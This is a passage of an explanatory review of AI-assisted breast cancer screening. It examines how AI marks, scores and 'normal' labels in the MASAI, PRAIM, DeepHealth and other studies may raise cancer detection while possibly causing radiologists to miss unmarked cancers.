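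A gain of that size is plausible but uncertain. In the first Dutch study, where every cancer was in an examination with at least an intermediate rating, sensitivity rose by 5.6 points, but the increase just missed statistical significance. In the second, the gain on marked cancers was 4.2 points when radiologists asked for the marks and 1.2 points when they saw them from the start. With a 10% miss rate, the second study's figures imply a net gain of about 3 points for marks on request and a net loss of about 0.4 points for marks from the start. The difference between the two timings could easily be due to chance.

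The 32-point loss is probably higher than it would be in ordinary screening. Readers can only lose cancers they would have found alone, and the Nottingham readers found 71% of the cancers the AI missed while recalling 79% of the falsely marked healthy women, which is far more than radiologists would recall in practice. The Dutch radiologists were stricter about recalls and found only 27% of their unmarked cancers without AI, so they could not have lost 32 points.

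Both groups also used sets in which at least half of the women had cancer. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes an editorial by Wolfe on the first Dutch study, which calls for tests in ordinary screening and points to the low-prevalence effect. Readers in a clinic have less reason to suspect an examination that the AI has passed, so they could miss a larger proportion of findable cancers than in these experiments, even if the loss in percentage points is smaller.

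Experience with the product might also change the effect. According to Hall, the Nottingham readers knew mammography well but had little practice with AI. With time, they might learn which cancers it tends to miss, but they might also trust it more after seeing it be right thousands of times in a row.

### Thresholds and local checks

Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to set their thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also want to avoid adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds on cases with no marks to 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Lowering a given algorithm's threshold adds marks, so only a more accurate algorithm could meet both aims. The product they tested already marked regions that scored 10 out of 100.

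In an editorial on the Nottingham study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worried that readers used to an AI that performs well might not notice if an update to the software or the mammography machine made it worse. Clauser recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. Such a test would show whether the AI had begun to miss more cancers, but not how many of those cancers the radiologists would still catch. In a second editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued for evaluating the radiologist and the AI together.

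## Screening trials and programmes that use AI marks

Older CAD brought little or no overall gain in most large studies of routine screening. Studies of current AI in Sweden, Germany, South Korea and the United States have had better results, all reporting more cancers found. Their main results are totals for all the women screened, but two also give separate counts for the examinations that the AI rated least suspicious, where a cancer would usually have no mark.

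### Scores, readers and marks in the Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the images to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and gives results for the first 80,000 women. The AI, Transpara 1.7, scored each examination from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. The table covers the 39,690 women in the AI group who had a score at that stage.

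| AI score | Examinations | Readers | Marks available | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 (0.2 per 1,000) |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 (4.7 per 1,000) |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 (72.3 per 1,000) |

Readers were told to turn the marks on only after a first look, but they could see the score from the start. On three-quarters of the examinations, the radiologist therefore knew before looking that the AI had rated the examination low-risk, and no marks appeared. Radiologists were also told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously harmless.

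The trial's designers hoped to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Low scores would make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores would make them less likely to miss a cancer. But a low score would also make them less likely to recall a woman who has cancer.

### More cancers found and slightly fewer interval cancers

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports cancer detection for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results, after two years of follow-up. The counts of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, come from ecancer's *AI-supported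 mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the 12% fall in the interval cancer rate was not (p = 0.41), with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The result met that criterion, with 44% fewer readings.

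Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. With the same 82 interval cancers but only 262 cancers found at screening, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 76.2%. Some of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at the next screen or never, and finding those raises sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers.

### Interval cancers as a test of harm

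The number of cancers found at screening can rise even if radiologists dismiss many unmarked cancers, because the women affected receive a normal result and are left out of that count. If a dismissed cancer causes symptoms before the next screen, it is counted as an interval cancer, whether or not the AI marked anything. Of the outcomes that screening programmes routinely collect, the number of interval cancers is the most likely to reveal harm. It is also important because interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

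The interval cancer rate combines marked and unmarked tumours, so gains on marked tumours can hide losses on unmarked ones. A slow-growing tumour that a reader dismisses may also go undiagnosed until the next screen, and so never be counted as an interval cancer.

Most interval cancers also could not have been caught by reading the mammogram more carefully. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme and found visible signs of cancer on the earlier mammogram in only 37 (31%). At that rate, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group would have been visible at screening. Any effect of AI on readers would have to be detected among roughly that many women, despite random variation in the total number of interval cancers.

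### Cancers with low scores

Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 low-scored examinations. Judging whether they would have found more without AI requires AI scores for the control group's cancers, but the researchers did not run the AI on those mammograms during the trial. Norwegian studies offer a substitute because researchers there ran AI on mammograms that radiologists had already double-read without it.

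Two Norwegian studies give different estimates of how many cancers MASAI's radiologists would be expected to find in low-scored examinations. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 26 of the 949 cancers found at screening (2.7%) had scores of 1 to 7. If the same share applied to the 203 cancers found in MASAI's control group at the interim stage, five or six would have had low scores, and radiologists in the AI group found six. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* covers the version of the software that MASAI used. In that study, double reading found 32 cancers in 80,136 low-scored examinations, or 0.4 per 1,000. That is twice MASAI's rate and would predict 12 cancers rather than six. Norway's programme screens somewhat older women, in whom cancer is more common, which probably explains part of the difference.

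The Norwegian figures are more useful for judging how much harm is possible. Another 61 cancers in those low-scored examinations were found later as interval cancers, so two radiologists reading without AI had caught only about a third of the total. Many of the rest were probably impossible to see. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers. Nineteen had low scores, and 12 of those were not visible even in hindsight.

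By the end of the trial, MASAI's AI group would have included about 40,000 low-scored examinations. At the higher Norwegian rate, double reading would have found about 16 cancers in them. If AI-supported readers had missed half of those, and all eight women had developed symptoms within two years, the AI group would have had eight more interval cancers. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of 25 between two groups of this size, so the trial could not have detected the increase. Preventing eight interval cancers among women with high scores would also have cancelled it out.

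Radiologists found more invasive cancers overall with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 with AI and 40 without). Lobular tumours can be subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the AI may tend to give them low scores, but note that a retrospective study did not support this. They also cite a Spanish study that found fewer lobular cancers with AI, again in small numbers. The Swedish difference could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.23), and the researchers compared many types of cancer.

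### Fewer readers or a reassuring score

Even a clear shortage of cancers with low AI scores in MASAI would not have shown that the AI caused radiologists to miss cancers, because only one radiologist read those examinations, instead of two. In the Norwegian sample of 949 cancers, 69 had scores below 10, and in 21 of those, only one of the two radiologists had picked out the cancer. A single reader chosen at random would have missed about half of the 21, or 15% of the 69, even without AI. The loss in MASAI might differ because second readers there could see the first reader's assessment. Radiologists who know that nobody will check their work may also read more carefully, which would reduce the loss.

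Examinations scored 10 had two readers in both groups, so the number of readers cannot explain gains among them. But radiologists in the AI group also saw the high score, could display marks, and had instructions to recall the most suspicious cases, and any of these could have contributed. The highest-scoring 1.2% of examinations contained 136 of the first 244 cancers. A trial could separate these influences by randomly hiding the marks or the scores while keeping the number of readers the same. MASAI was designed to test the AI-supported procedure as a whole, which is what a screening programme would adopt.

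Lång and colleagues concluded from the interim results that the AI did not seem to have introduced harmful automation bias, since the rate of false recalls had not changed. This is good evidence that readers were not simply obeying false marks, but weak evidence about errors of omission, which lower the number of recalls. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow if AI comes to be seen as safe. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing trust may explain why detection increased more in the full trial (29%) than in the interim analysis (20%). Radiologists who have learned to trust the AI's high scores probably trust its low scores too.

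### The German programme's labels and alerts

The German PRAIM study followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of them used the AI viewer.

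The software, made by Vara, gave a result only when its confidence was high. It labelled 57% of examinations "normal", and radiologists could see this label in their worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until the radiologist had read the examination. If the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. The remaining examinations had neither a label nor an alert.

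After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. As with older CAD, the increase was clearest for DCIS, with 1.4 cases per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group. The difference in invasive cancers, 5.2 versus 4.8 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

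Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with Nishikawa's estimate of one useful mark in 2,000 for older CAD. That may be why radiologists took these alerts much more seriously. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would have been missed without the alert. That is probably true of most of them, but as with older CAD, radiologists may have done some first searches less carefully because they expected an alert.

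The alert also does not protect a woman whose cancer the AI rates as unsuspicious. If the label "normal" makes a radiologist hurry, the software does not prompt a second look.

### Cancers in examinations labelled normal

Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, 30 seconds on those with no label or alert, and 99 seconds on those the AI rated highly suspicious. The study could not measure reading times in the control group, so how much of the difference the label caused is unknown. The first Dutch eye-tracking study found that radiologists read clearly normal mammograms more quickly even without the AI's rating, and a fifth faster still when they could see it.

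In PRAIM, the software also analysed the control group's mammograms, but the readers in that group used an ordinary viewer and did not see the results. This makes the study unusually informative, because outcomes for examinations that the software labelled normal can be compared between the two groups. These figures are not adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Examinations the AI labelled normal | AI group | Control group |
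|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found 36 at the control group's rate. On a simple test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Such a difference would appear if the label made radiologists miss cancers.

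The recall figures do not fit that explanation. If radiologists had searched less, or had dismissed doubtful findings because of the label, they should have recalled fewer women, but they recalled slightly more. In 59% of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the other could still raise a concern without having seen the label. This would dilute any effect but should not reverse it.

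Differences between the groups could also have produced the gap. Some radiologists read the normal-labelled examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this partly because colleagues' annotations were easier to display at a consensus conference if everyone had used the same viewer, and partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, the control group had a larger share of the examinations that the AI had not labelled normal, and more cancer to find.

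For the main results, Eisemann and colleagues addressed this by weighting the data to balance the two groups by who read the examinations and how the AI had labelled them. Weighting widened the difference in detection from 6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000 to 6.7 against 5.7. Comparing only normal-labelled examinations, as in the table, removes the imbalance in labels but not the differences between radiologists. Some pairs almost always used the AI viewer and others hardly ever did, and they may have worked at sites with different recall habits. Radiologists who saw something worrying on a normal-labelled examination might also have switched to the ordinary viewer before reporting it. That would shift cancers into the control group, though it should have shifted recalls as well.

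The raw data are therefore consistent with a loss of up to about 16 cancers among 155,000 women, but do not show that any were lost. Such a loss would barely affect the total. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the normal-labelled examinations, and every cancer in them had gone undetected, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%.

Neither group's count includes cancers that everyone missed. The researchers followed women for as little as 200 days, which was long enough to confirm diagnoses after a recall but too short to count interval cancers. They planned to review interval cancers after two to three years, along with the cases in which radiologists had rejected an alert.

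### General radiologists in the United States

On 21 July 2026, *Radiology* published a study by McCabe and colleagues of more than 577,000 mammograms from 109 American sites. McCabe works for DeepHealth, which makes the AI software used in the study. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that the study's 60 general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before they had AI and 4.99 with it. The rate with AI was close to the 4.76 per 1,000 found by 35 breast imaging specialists using the same software. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly with AI.

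The general radiologists also recalled more women, 10.4% instead of 9.06%, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. Their greater willingness to recall explains little of the increase in detection. If 6 women in 1,000 had a detectable cancer, the bell-curve model predicts that a lower threshold for recall alone would have led them to find about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the actual increase was 1.23.

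*Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance to the level* describes a two-stage workflow. In the first stage, the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas and rated them while the radiologist was reading. In the second, called Safeguard Review, a breast imaging expert reviewed the examination if the radiologist had decided against recall but the AI had flagged it as suspicious. The published totals combine both stages, so part of the improvement came from the experts rather than from general radiologists reading with marks.

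Like the German alert, Safeguard Review covers only what the AI flags as suspicious, so a general radiologist who dismisses an unmarked cancer gets no second opinion. The study cannot show whether such dismissals became more common, because it had no data on interval cancers or other missed cancers and compared periods before and after the sites introduced the AI. Pesapane contrasted the study with the Nottingham experiment, published a week earlier, in which readers did much worse on cancers the AI had missed. The two results are compatible, because a site that finds 1.23 more cancers per 1,000 women overall could be finding 1.4 more marked cancers and 0.17 fewer unmarked ones.

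### Other ways of using AI in screening

In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, combines this result with those of MASAI and a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two readers, but advises against using the combined figure because the three studies tested different things. AI-STREAM comes closest to testing how AI affects a single reader, since it did not remove a second one, but its detection figures do not separate the cancers that AI marked from those it did not.

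A Spanish trial published in March 2026 went further than MASAI and left low-risk examinations to the AI alone. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. A low score cannot mislead a radiologist who never sees the examination, but every cancer in those examinations goes undetected, including the few that a reader would have caught despite the score. Whether that is worse than a hurried reading depends on how many cancers hurried readers still find. In PRAIM, readers found one in about 7,700 examinations labelled normal.

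### Scoring the mammograms read without AI

The published totals do not show how many women with unmarked cancers did worse than they would have without AI. Scores for whole examinations are only a rough guide to which cancers had marks, because an examination can have a high score due to a harmless spot in the other breast. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that only 1.8% of cancers detected by Norwegian screening were in the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, but the researchers did not check whether the AI's marks were in the right place.

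MASAI's researchers are well placed to fill part of this gap. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team was running the same AI on the control group's mammograms to compare radiologists' performance with and without it on low-scored and high-scored examinations. The team was also reviewing the interval cancers to see which had been visible at screening. A computer assigned the women to groups at random, so differences between the women would be a much less plausible explanation for a shortage of low-scored cancers in the AI group than for the shortage in PRAIM. But with perhaps 7 to 16 such cancers expected in each group, only a very large loss would be distinguishable from chance, and the lack of a second reader would remain a possible cause.
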